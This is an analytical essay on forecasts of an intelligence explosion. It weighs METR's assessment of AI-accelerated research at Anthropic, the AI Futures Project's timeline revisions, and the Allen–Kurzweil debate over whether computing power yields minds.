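Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by another co-author, explains that 2027 was Kokotajlo's most likely year for an intelligence explosion, not the team's median forecast. Kokotajlo's own median moved to 2028 while they were writing, and the others had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. The post suggests reading the scenario as roughly the fastest fifth of possible outcomes.

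| Forecast made | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion, Kokotajlo's median | 2028 |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder, the model's central date | May 2031 |
| December 2025 | Superintelligence, the model's central date | July 2034 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder, Kokotajlo's median | Mid-2028, previously late 2029 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher, Kokotajlo's forecast | Even chance before 2029 |
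| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher, all the authors | Probably 2027 |

The dates are for different milestones, so they do not form a single series. An Automated Coder is AI so useful that a leading company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. A Superhuman AI Researcher is a harder milestone, reached when a company would prefer a staff of only AI researchers to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

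AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicted full automation of programming three to five years later than the team's earlier model had. The Project attributed the delay largely to a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up AI research before programming was fully automated. 一色's Japanese article *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* gives the central dates as 2031 for artificial general intelligence and 2034 for artificial superintelligence, but attributes the delay to shortages of electricity, chips and data centres. Kokotajlo's own forecast was "around 2030", according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*.

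In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) explain that four changes moved Kokotajlo's date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. They switched to METR's new set of tasks and added three recent models. Kokotajlo also shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years of work to one, because Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

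A simple extrapolation shows how much the last two inputs matter. At 2,000 working hours a year, going from Opus 4.5's 27 minutes to three years takes nearly fourteen doublings, or a little over six years at the old rate. Reaching one year takes twelve doublings, or about four years at the new rate. The faster doubling accounts for about twenty months of the difference, and the lower requirement for another six. The Project forecasts earlier dates, partly because it thinks each doubling may come faster than the last.

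By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, doubted whether any finite time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder. They preferred to extrapolate uplift instead, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. They assumed that the part of the uplift above 1 doubles at regular intervals, so an uplift of 1.5 would become 2, then 3, then 5. Their forecast dates moved only slightly earlier.

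They also extrapolated the companies' revenue, which can be misleading. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- or fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so growth in the total would speed up as Anthropic's share rose, even if neither company was growing faster than before.

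The largest revision came on 10 November 2026, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues concluded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028. Their biggest reason was METR's report that the pace of progress at Anthropic had doubled, with AI responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this they calculated that AI's contribution alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

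| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| The Project's full model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent growth of AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the research benefit of each point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
| A simple feedback model by Tom Davidson | Some time in 2027 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research that AI performs | Late 2027 |
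| Extending staff members' own estimates of their uplift | Mid-2028 |

The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of them extend the same recent burst of progress at one company. Their forecasts also depend on how that progress unfolded. When Lifland and colleagues required their model to match an earlier speed-up of 1.2 in May as well as one of 1.7 in November, it forecast later dates.

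Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given under a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress this much by November. This could be chance, but it is more likely that the model was wrong or that METR's estimate is too high. The input at fault is the effect of AI on research before full automation, which had also delayed the dates in December 2025. A forecast that moves out by several years and back again within twenty months, largely because of one input, can't be accurate to within a year or two. Each revision did come with an explanation of what had changed, which most of the individual forecasters didn't give.

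### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Much now depends on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). For this assessment, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal records, including test scores for unreleased models.

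To measure the pace of progress, METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one scale. It compared how fast Anthropic's scores rose before October 2025 with how fast they have risen since. The new rate was 1.9 times the old, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR judged that the pace had doubled, but it would not have been surprised by a ratio of 1.3 or 3.

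Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who saw only the public models could argue that Anthropic's scores had jumped once and then continued to rise at the old rate. That explanation no longer fits when the unreleased models are included. But when METR included the models of all developers, the speed-up fell to 1.4. METR said this might be because Anthropic had understated its earlier scores, which would exaggerate the recent rise, or because its models are less closely tuned to tests than other companies' models.

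METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Its 80% figure for AI's share was a guess, and it thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. Researchers at Anthropic mostly used AI as an assistant. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish noted METR's conclusion that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

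Anthropic's employees gave a far higher figure. In informal polls, those with access to the best internal model said they were about twelve times as productive as they would be without AI, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because people had given them with little thought and because individual productivity is not the same as the pace of a whole company. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic for relying on a small staff survey. METR had good reason to be cautious, because experienced programmers in its 2025 trial believed that AI tools had made them about 20% faster when the tools had slowed them down by 19%.

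Still, twelvefold productivity and a doubled pace can both be right, because AI may speed up only part of the work. Suppose it speeds up 55% of the work twelvefold and leaves the remaining 45%, such as waiting for experiments to finish, as slow as before. A project that used to take 100 days then takes 45 + 55/12, or about 50 days. Even infinitely fast AI would only cut it to 45 days.

Outsiders can't check most of this. METR sent Anthropic a report of about a hundred pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would help competitors go faster. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an earlier case. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was not yet speeding up its research "by a factor of 2". In the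 private version of its report, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and acknowledged that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it depends on them for access, and one of the report's co-authors received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the project, as Mother Jones notes. These ties don't make the findings false. Both the evaluators and Anthropic also had some reason to be cautious about the findings, since Anthropic's chief executive was calling for a slowdown during the study.

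The more serious objections concern what METR measured. The index covers well-specified tasks, which a computer can mark automatically. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, report METR's own warning that progress on messier work may not have sped up as much. Infobae adds that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make ordinary progress afterwards look fast. OpenAI, using a similar measure, found only a small increase in its own pace, so either something unusual is happening at Anthropic or one of the two measurements is misleading. On the data published so far, a modest speed-up from AI at the leading companies is well supported, and a doubling is plausible for one of them.

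### From a faster pace to an explosion

If the pace of AI progress doubled, human-level AI would arrive sooner. A milestone sixteen years away at the old pace would be eight years away at the new one. Doubling would not by itself be an intelligence explosion, which requires the pace to keep rising because of the progress already made.

Lifland and colleagues used figures that put the speed-up in AI progress at 1.2 in May and 1.7 in November. The part above 1 therefore grew 3.5-fold in six months, from 0.2 to 0.7. If it kept multiplying at that rate, AI would be progressing ten times as fast about a year later, in late 2027. But if the figure for May should have been 1.4, the same calculation gives early 2029. Nobody knows the speed-up in either month to within 0.2, so this kind of extrapolation can't distinguish between the two dates.

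METR found no bottleneck in algorithms, data or computing power that would clearly stop further progress within twelve months, but it had changed its mind about the possible bottlenecks several times and was not confident. Mowshowitz found the report unsurprising. Without a deliberate slowdown, he would be surprised if nothing close to a Superhuman AI Researcher existed by the end of 2028.

Progress after that depends on how quickly research becomes harder. Suppose each doubling of AI's ability makes its research twice as fast, and the first doubling takes a year. If each doubling takes 1.5 times as much research as the last, the doublings take 12 months, then 9, then 6.75, and an unlimited number of them would fit into four years. If each takes three times as much research, they take 12 months, then 18, then 27, and progress slows down. The dividing line is a factor of two, where every doubling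 takes a year. This model adds increasing difficulty to Yudkowsky's chain reaction.

Thorstad thinks the growing difficulty of research will outweigh the help from AI. His most general argument is that good ideas become harder to find once researchers have found the easy ones. American regulators approved more than forty drugs for every billion dollars of research in the 1950s, after adjusting for inflation, and fewer than one in the 2000s. Chip-makers kept up Moore's law from 1971 to 2014 only by increasing their research effort eighteenfold. Replacing human researchers with AI would not make the remaining ideas any easier to find.

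His figure for chips supports his conclusion less than it first seems to. Over those 43 years, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times while research effort rose eighteenfold, so each doubling needed only about 15% more research effort than the last. That is far below the 100% increase that would stop an explosion. If every doubling of transistors had also doubled the amount of research, chip progress would have sped up enormously.

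Better chips do not design their successors on their own. Thorstad addresses this point with a second argument, that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. A survey he cites found that exponential increases in computing power had brought only linear improvement in chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and the search for oil. The number of transistors on the best chips grew about 33-million-fold in fifty years, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times as intelligent.

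Defenders of the intelligence explosion hypothesis can reply that the result depends on the scale used to measure ability. Chess players measure skill by Elo ratings, on which each 400-point gain multiplies the odds of winning by ten, so a linear rise in Elo is an exponential rise in the odds. No one has shown which scale suits the ability to do AI research, so neither Thorstad's figures nor an extrapolation of test scores settles the question.

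Thorstad's argument from bottlenecks is harder to answer. If AI can speed up nine-tenths of a process but not the last tenth, the whole process can become at most ten times as fast. Chip factories and power stations take time to build however clever the designer is, and transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom. The best reply is that even a tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress every year, which might well exceed what people can predict or control. Thorstad would not call that a singularity, which he defines as growth by several orders of magnitude. His argument is much stronger against growth on that scale than against a few years of very fast progress.

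Thorstad also examines the main philosophical arguments in favour. David Chalmers claimed that an increase in intelligence always leads to a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. His example was Alan Turing, who was somewhat more able than the average person and helped to invent the computer, while the average person invented nothing comparable. Thorstad answers that this is one case from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer.

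Bostrom calculates AI's rate of improvement by dividing the effort applied to improving it by the difficulty of each improvement, and gives reasons to expect high effort and low difficulty. For instance, an AI could read the whole Library of Congress or run on more hardware. Thorstad accepts that such improvements are likely but sees no reason to expect them to continue through many rounds. He notes that people already have the Library of Congress and that it has helped them only to a limited extent.

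The same objection applies to METR's findings, which cover one company during one year. They are much better evidence than the example of Turing, because METR measured AI helping to build AI. But they describe the start of the process, when the easiest improvements may not have run out. To show that an explosion was under way, METR would have to find the pace still rising after AI had taken over most of the research. At Anthropic in October 2026, people were still doing the most important parts.

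## The argument that computing power does not bring understanding

Forecasts based on computing power assume that once computers are fast enough, someone will find the software for a human-level mind. In October 2011 Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves disputed this in *The Singularity Isn't Near*, an essay for MIT Technology Review. They thought a singularity might happen one day, but not by 2045, the year Kurzweil had given. They argued that faster hardware would only run existing programs faster, and that writing much cleverer ones would first require a science of human thought, which researchers had barely begun.

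### Three ways to get the software

AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* (2015) breaks the essay down into premises, which run roughly as follows:

1. Human-level AI needs software as well as hardware.
2. The software has to come from a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, from a way of copying brains, or from inventing something equivalent from scratch.
3. Scientists are unlikely to understand the brain in enough detail by 2045.
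4. Engineers are unlikely to be able to copy a brain by 2045, because even a good scan does not show how the parts behave.
5. AI researchers are unlikely to invent an equivalent by 2045, because they are far from it and their progress is not speeding up enough.
6. Human-level AI is therefore unlikely by 2045.

Few people reject the first premise, and even Vinge expected the software to be difficult. The conclusion is less secure than any single premise, because one successful route would overturn it. Suppose someone gives each route a 70% chance of failing by 2045. If the routes were independent, the chance of all three failing would be 0.7³, or about 34%. Allen and Greaves gave partly the same reasons for pessimism about each route, so the chance would be higher than that, but it could not exceed 70%.

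Elsewhere in the essay they wrote as if understanding cognition were the only route. *Existential risk from AI* quotes their claim that "without having a scientifically deep understanding of cognition, we can’t create the software". This claim is much stronger than the second premise, and a single mind made by copying or training without that understanding would refute it.

They also attacked Kurzweil's "law of accelerating returns", his claim that information technology improves exponentially. In a passage reproduced in *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011), they objected that such laws describe past progress and "will work until they don't". Kurzweil answered that many separate technology projects, taken together, are like a gas, which behaves very predictably even though nobody can predict the path of one molecule. He added that when engineers could no longer shrink vacuum tubes, the pressure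 to find a replacement grew.

The comparison with a gas is loose, because physicists can derive the behaviour of a gas from the motion of its molecules, but nobody has derived Moore's law from the behaviour of engineers. Kurzweil was still right that hardware would keep improving after 2011. The remaining question is about software, which was the point of the first premise.

### The complexity brake

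Allen and Greaves based their third premise on what they called the complexity brake. They argued that as scientists study a natural system more deeply, they need more specialised knowledge to describe it and their theories become more complicated. Each advance in understanding the brain therefore reveals more complexity, which slows the next advance. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes their example that the more closely researchers look at the brain's neural structure, the more variation they find.

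They also thought neuroscience advanced in irregular jumps, such as the discoveries of long-term potentiation (a lasting strengthening of synapses after heavy use), of the columns of cells in the cortex, and of the brain's ability to reorganise itself. Such breakthroughs don't arrive on schedule, so a forecaster can't predict them by extending a curve.

Kurzweil answered that the tools of neuroscience, especially brain scanning, were themselves improving exponentially. That does not rule out a brake on progress. If instruments doubled the amount of data they gathered every two years, but each new level of detail took four times as much data as the last, researchers would need about four years for every level, and progress would be steady rather than accelerating.

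Steady progress could still be enough. At four years a level, researchers would get through eight levels between 2011 and 2043, and twenty by 2091. Nobody knows how many levels there are, or how many of them matter to someone who only wants to build a mind. Allen and Greaves said that progress was slow and that much remained to be done, but they measured neither, so a reader can't tell whether researchers would finish before 2045. AI Impacts makes a similar criticism of their essay.

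The biomedical engineer Gerald Loeb later described much the same problem in *Why we needn't fear the "singularity"* (2015). He wrote that forecasters were counting transistors until there were as many as the brain has neurons, while neuroscientists were finding that one neuron does far more than one transistor. He compared this with space travel in the twentieth century, when rockets improved enormously but astronomers expanded the known universe even faster, so its edge moved further out of reach.

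His comparison also shows why the brake is a weak argument about dates. The discovery of distant galaxies did not move the moon any further away. Similarly, finding unexpected chemistry in a neuron adds to the work of building a mind only if the mind depends on that chemistry. Some discoveries will matter and others will not, and counting them does not show which ones do.

A growing list of open questions is also a poor measure of ignorance. Yarkoni, in *If we already understood the brain, would we even know it?*, suggests that people who say "we don't really understand the brain" mean they can think of questions about it that they can't answer. New findings let researchers ask questions that nobody could have asked before, so the list may get longer while their understanding improves.

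### How much design fits in a genome

Kurzweil's most distinctive reply was that the brain cannot be as complicated as Allen and Greaves supposed, because its design must fit in the genome. In *Kurzweil responds* (2011), published a week after their essay, he complained that Allen seemed not to have read *The Singularity Is Near*, the book in which Kurzweil had already made this argument.

The human genome has about three billion letters. Each letter is one of four kinds, so it takes two binary digits to record, and the whole genome takes about 750 million bytes, which Kurzweil rounds up to 800 million. Much of the genome is repetitive, so it can be compressed a great deal without losing information. Science 2.0's *After singularity music quality will be even crappier it now* quotes him putting the compressed size at about 50 million bytes. He has also given figures from 23 million to 100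 million bytes.

The brain has about 100 trillion connections. A list of them would have to identify the neuron at the end of each one. Identifying one neuron out of 10¹¹ takes 37 binary digits, or about five bytes, so the list would take up some 500 trillion bytes, about ten million times the size of the compressed genome. The genome therefore can't specify each connection separately, and Kurzweil infers that it must specify repeating patterns. He estimates that the cortex contains about a billion pattern-recognising mechanisms, and that the cerebellum repeats its own patterns of neurons billions of times.

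This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that genes specify every circuit individually, but circuits can be unique even if genes don't specify each one. Snowflakes all form by the same simple process, yet each is different because it meets slightly different conditions as it falls. Chance and experience could similarly make every circuit in a brain different. Kurzweil accepts that learning adds a significant amount of information, and says that the same is true of AI systems.

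The biologist PZ Myers objected to the whole approach in 2010, when Kurzweil made a similar argument. In a passage reprinted in Gizmodo's *Ray Kurzweil does not understand the brain*, Myers says that the genome contains molecular tools and rules for when cells should use them, not a design for a brain. The brain forms as cells respond to one another, and biologists understand only a tiny fraction of those interactions. Someone would have to simulate all of development to get from the genome to a brain. Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) points out that the two men partly agreed. Kurzweil denied claiming that anyone could work out the brain from the genome alone. He claimed only that the genome's size limits how much information a brain contains before it meets its environment.

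In a passage of *The Singularity Is Near* collected in *Responses to contrarianism in AI (luddites, pessimists, and victims of negativity bias)*, Ray Kurzweil concluded that the brain's design is manageable. His conclusion assumes that a short specification produces a system that people can understand, which is often untrue.

The mathematician John Conway's Game of Life is a counterexample. It runs on a grid of squares, each alive or dead. At every step, a dead square with exactly three live neighbours comes alive, a live square with two or three live neighbours survives, and every other square dies or stays dead. Despite these simple rules, enthusiasts have built computers out of patterns on the grid. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop. The Game of Life can run any program, so the same limit applies to it. Someone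 who knows the rules perfectly may still have no way to find out what a pattern will do except to run it.

Other short specifications produce systems that are easy to understand, such as a crystal or a sheet of wallpaper, so we can't infer from the size of the genome whether a brain is easy or hard to understand. The repetition does help, because a researcher who explained one of Kurzweil's pattern recognisers would know a lot about the other billion. But what a person thinks also depends on how the recognisers connect and what each has learned. In Edge's *One Half an Argument*, Kurzweil estimates that a description of the brain's connections alone would contain a million times as much information as the genome. An explanation of an adult mind has to deal with the finished brain, whose complexity he puts at about a billion times that of its design in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always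 Near’*.

The genome argument is more relevant to building a mind. A human brain starts learning with at most tens of millions of bytes of inherited design, so a program that learns as well as a child might be no longer than that, which is shorter than large software products. But knowing that a short program exists does not help much in finding it. A program of fifty million bytes has 400 million binary digits, so there are 2 to the power of 400 million possible programs of that length. Evolution produced one that works, but Cotra estimated that this took 10⁴¹ FLOP of computation. That program also runs only inside a living cell, so nobody could simply copy it onto a computer.

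### Copying what nobody can explain

Allen and Greaves argued that engineers would have to understand the brain even to copy it, however long that takes. In a comparison quoted in Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity*, they said that a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy would not be enough to simulate its flight, because the programmer would also have to know how the parts work together. The brain's equivalent of that diagram is a connectome, a map of its neurons and the connections between them. It shows which neurons are connected, but not how one responds when another fires or how the connection changes with use.

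The science journalist John Horgan, who has argued against a near singularity since 2008, puts more weight on the neural code, the rule that relates patterns of spikes to the information they carry. In Scientific American's *Artificial brains are imminent...not!*, he counts synapses and spikes and gets at least 10¹⁵ operations per second, in line with Carlsmith's central figure. Horgan agrees with the forecasters about this number and how soon computers would reach it, but disagrees about what would follow.

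Horgan's reason is that nobody knows what the spikes mean. A neuron's message might depend only on how many times it fires, or also on when it fires. If timing matters to the nearest millisecond, ten spikes in one second could be arranged in more than 10²³ ways, and each arrangement could carry a different message. Horgan adds that the brain may use many codes at once and keep changing them as it learns. Nautilus' *The big problem with big science ventures* also reports that neuroscientists understand the code only in rare cases.

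Horgan's examples were two brain simulations on supercomputers. Dharmendra Modha of IBM had built one with about as many neurons as a cat's brain. Henry Markram, who ran the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland, complained that Modha's neurons were far too simple to be called neurons, and used much more detailed ones in his own simulation. Neither simulation had senses or could control a body, and both produced activity like that of a brain asleep or having an epileptic seizure. Horgan concluded that neuroscientists "don’t know what to include in a simulation and what to leave out".

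This is a serious problem for anyone who wants a simplified copy of the brain, but less so for someone willing to copy nearly everything. A photocopier can reproduce a page in a language nobody can read, while a person retyping the page would have to tell letters from smudges. Similarly, a copy that reproduced every spike to the millisecond, along with the changes that come with learning, would reproduce the neural code, whatever it was. But the estimated computing power needed for emulation rises by many orders of magnitude as the level of detail increases.

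Within days of the essay, Lincoln Cannon replied in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* (2011) that people can scan and model systems they do not understand. If thought depends on the pattern of activity in a brain and not on the material, a detailed enough model would think, even though nobody could explain how. Allen had objected that a scan would have to capture how a brain functions as well as how it is arranged. Cannon accepted this and pointed to functional magnetic resonance imaging, which records brain activity over time. But this method tracks changes in blood flow over seconds, in blocks of tissue that each contain many thousands of neurons, while a spike in a single neuron lasts about a thousandth of a second. Cannon may be right that copying a brain doesn't require a theory of the mind, but his example doesn't show that anyone will soon have the measurements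 needed to do it.

The economist Robin Hanson, whose book *The Age of Em* imagines a society of copied minds, makes a more careful case for brain emulation. In *When Simulations Replace Reality*, Horgan asked him how engineers could emulate brains that scientists can't explain. Hanson answered that they need only know how each type of brain cell processes signals, not why those cells together produce a mind. He compared this with running an old program on a new computer. Programmers can write an emulator that makes the new machine behave like the old one, and the program will run even if nobody remembers how it works.

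People who write an emulator usually have a manual that states exactly what the old machine does with each instruction. No such manual exists for neurons, and research on single cortical neurons shows how hard one may be to write. Hanson lists three things that engineers still lack for his method: cheap enough computers, detailed enough scans, and models of every type of cell. He expects all three "within roughly a century", so he could accept the fourth premise, which goes only as far as 2045. Hanson agrees with Allen and Greaves that a copy requires knowledge of the parts, but they disagree about whether it also requires knowledge of the whole.

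The example of the bird supports Hanson on that question. A sufficiently exact working copy of a bird's body would fly even if its maker knew no aerodynamics. The inventors of the aeroplane took a different approach. They knew some aerodynamics but very little about feathers, and they did not copy a bird. The computer scientist Edward Fredkin remarked in 1977 that "we still don’t understand feathers, but we can fly". Marr also wrote about feathers, arguing that studying them would not explain flight. Both men could be right, because the inventors needed a partial theory of flight but not a full account of birds.

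### Whether any model could succeed

Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith go further than Allen and Greaves. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, they argue that human-level AI will never be possible. They say the brain is a complex system, meaning that no mathematical model can reliably predict its behaviour. In their view, the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the brain in software, which would require a model that can predict the brain's behaviour. They conclude that neither human-level AI nor a singularity is possible. Rapaport (2023) sets out this reasoning in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* and then rejects it.

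Rapaport's main objection to Landgrebe and Smith is that they confuse two meanings of "cannot": that nobody now knows how to model complex systems fully, and that nobody ever could. They say they mean the second, and cite Turing's proof about programs as an example of mathematical impossibility. But Turing derived a contradiction from the assumption that a general method exists, while they mostly show that existing methods fail. To rule out new mathematics, they appeal to the opinions of the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg. Rapaport also found that a textbook Landgrebe and Smith cite on complex systems rejects the idea that such systems are impossible to understand.

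Their closest argument to a proof is that any approximate model of a complex system will drift exponentially away from reality. Rapaport takes this to mean that the calculation would take too long. It makes better sense as a point about chaos, the growth of tiny differences that limits weather forecasts. But a simulated storm that drifts away from the real one is still a realistic storm. Likewise, a copied mind might have different thoughts from the original after a few seconds and still be a mind. Chaos would prevent anyone from predicting exactly what a particular person will do, but building a mind doesn't require that prediction.

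Rapaport also rejects the claim that a machine could do what people do only by emulation. It could use a different method, and it would only have to fall somewhere within the range of human ability, without matching any one person. Rapaport compares Landgrebe and Smith's argument to saying that nobody can reach the moon because no ladder is long enough. The machine would not have to be perfect either. Landgrebe and Smith want self-driving cars to be as reliable as a mathematical proof, but human drivers aren't that reliable. Every model leaves something out, and people get by with a very incomplete picture of the world.

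They thought it impossible even to begin collecting enough data to train a network to respond appropriately throughout any conversation, a claim that has aged especially badly. Today's chatbots still make mistakes, but they come much closer to responding this well than anyone who believed the claim would have expected.

### Two conclusions from one argument

Readers of Allen and Greaves's essay may conclude that nobody will build a human-level mind soon. They may also conclude that building one, or matching the brain's computing power, would not explain how minds work. These two conclusions depend on different premises.

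| Premise | Does "no mind soon" depend on it? | Does "no explanation" depend on it? | Who disputes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware does not supply the software | Yes | No | None of these critics |
| Understanding the brain will be slow | Yes | Only if the claim is that an explanation is far off | Kurzweil |
| Copying a brain will be slow | Yes | No | Cannon |
| Inventing or training an equivalent will be slow | Yes | No | Kurzweil |
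| A working mind does not come with an explanation | No | Yes | None of these critics |

The first conclusion is now the weaker of the two, mainly because of the fourth row. Kurzweil noted in his reply that much of AI had already progressed without significant insight into how the brain does similar things. Since then, developers have trained systems with far broader abilities than any that existed in 2011, without the science of thought that Allen and Greaves considered necessary. They could still be right about 2045, because nobody has yet built AI that matches people across all intellectual work. But a forecaster who still expects a long wait now has to explain why training in particular will fall short, because slow progress in neuroscience is no longer a sufficient reason.

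Cannon's and Hanson's replies affect only the first conclusion. Both describe ways of building a mind without understanding it, so both accept that building one would not necessarily explain it. The same is true of Rapaport's case for imperfect machines, since a machine could perform well enough without anyone knowing why. The neuroscientist Alexandre Pouget made the critics' point about simulation in 2014, when he signed a letter criticising a large European brain project. Freethought Blogs' *What are you going to simulate?* (2014) quotes him as saying that simulations are valuable but would not be enough to explain how the brain works.

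It is harder to show that an explanation is far off, or that people will never find one. The complexity brake supports both claims, but complicated parts do not always produce a system that is complicated to explain. Rapaport borrows the physicist Frank Wilczek's example of a balloonist, who can rely on the temperature and pressure of the gas in her balloon and would fly worse if she tried to follow its atoms. Kurzweil similarly claims that what a brain region does is often simpler than the neurons that make it up. If he is right, researchers could explain the region without explaining every cell. Hanson adds that explanation is a matter of degree, since biologists only partly understand muscle and blood and have still made working replacements for some organs.

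Balloonists can ignore the atoms because physicists worked out which quantities to measure instead. Nobody has yet identified the equivalent quantities for most of what the brain does. Researchers could pause a working copy of a brain, change one connection and run it again from the same moment, which they can't do with a living person. This would help them search for those quantities, but they would still have to decide what to look for.

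## Experiments on whether a complete description yields understanding

Nobody has a complete description of any brain, so nobody can test directly whether one would lead to an explanation. Engineers do have complete descriptions of computer chips and know how the chips work. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) treated a chip like an animal's brain and checked whether the usual methods of neuroscience would reveal its design.

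### A microprocessor treated as a brain

Jonas and Kording studied the MOS 6502, the chip that ran the Apple I computer and, in a nearly identical version, Atari's games console. A team of enthusiasts had removed its casing, photographed the silicon through a microscope and traced the connections between its 3,510 transistors, the tiny switches that carry out its computations. The result was in effect the chip's connectome. The enthusiasts used it to write a simulator accurate enough to run the original games, and Jonas and Kording recorded every transistor while the simulated chip started up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

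Engineering students learn that such a chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out and then fetches the next. An instruction might be to add the numbers in two small stores called registers. The adding circuit consists of logic gates, each made of a few transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether their analyses would lead towards this explanation.

One analysis imitated studies of brain damage by disabling the transistors one at a time and checking whether each game still started. Losing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, while losing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Losing any one of the remaining 385 stopped some games but not others. These transistors do simple jobs, such as helping to add two digits, and a game fails if it needs that job while starting. Someone who knew nothing about computers might wrongly conclude that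 some of them exist specifically to run Donkey Kong.

Neuroscientists also measure how a neuron's firing rate changes with what an animal sees. Jonas and Kording counted each time a transistor switched on as a spike and compared the spikes with the brightness of the last pixel drawn on the screen. A few transistors responded strongly to particular levels of brightness, much as some neurons in the visual system do. But none of the five they plotted had a direct role in setting the brightness. The transistors' activity and the picture probably both changed as the game moved from one stage to the next.

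They analyzed the connections with an algorithm that other researchers had developed to find types of neuron in brain maps. It sorted the transistors into groups, including one that stores data and one that controls access to the registers. These groups are real, but the chip has only one physical type of transistor, and the grouping doesn't show how the parts work together to carry out an instruction.

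Other methods also recovered parts of how the chip works. Jonas and Kording reduced all the activity to six patterns, some of which matched the chip's clock and the signal for reading or writing memory. A statistical test of which regions influence which others found some true connections but missed an obvious one. Average activity in each region showed rhythms resembling brain waves, but these were by-products of the computation.

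Jonas and Kording accept that the differences between a chip and a brain call for caution in comparing them. Neurons are noisy, slow and varied, and each has far more inputs than a transistor. Evolution shaped them over hundreds of millions of years, while a small team designed the 6502 in a few years. But Jonas and Kording argue that many of the differences should have made the chip easier to understand, since it is small and has no noise, and experimenters can change any part of it. They see little reason to expect the same methods to work better on a brain.

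This is a good answer about size and noise, but a weaker one about specialisation. A processor runs every program on the same few circuits, so researchers can learn little about any particular game by damaging one transistor. Jonas and Kording acknowledge that mammalian brains are much more specialised, and damage to the visual cortex can leave a person blind but not deaf. They also point out that their damage experiment would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation instead of starting a game.

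The study shows that the standard methods of the time could not explain the chip even with a perfect record, but it leaves open whether other methods could. It also supports the hope of copying a brain without explaining it, because the researchers used the connectome to produce a working copy of the chip. But the copy worked because engineers already knew exactly how a transistor responds to its inputs.

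### The worm

For neurons, that knowledge is mostly missing, even in the animal whose wiring biologists have known longest. *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm a millimetre long, has 302 neurons. John White and colleagues published a map of its nervous system in 1986, after fifteen years of tracing neurons by hand on printed micrographs. According to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues), the map included about 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 gap junctions, which are direct electrical links between cells. It combined parts of several worms. Later maps showed that as many as 40 to 50% of synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex.

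Forty years later, nobody has a working copy of the worm. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, has produced a simulated worm that crawls, but its neurons drive its body without receiving any sensory feedback. A newer model, BAAIWorm, adds that feedback. Its worm zigzags towards an attractive chemical, using 136 simulated neurons and 96 muscles. Real worms also learn, sleep, search for mates and seek out a preferred temperature.

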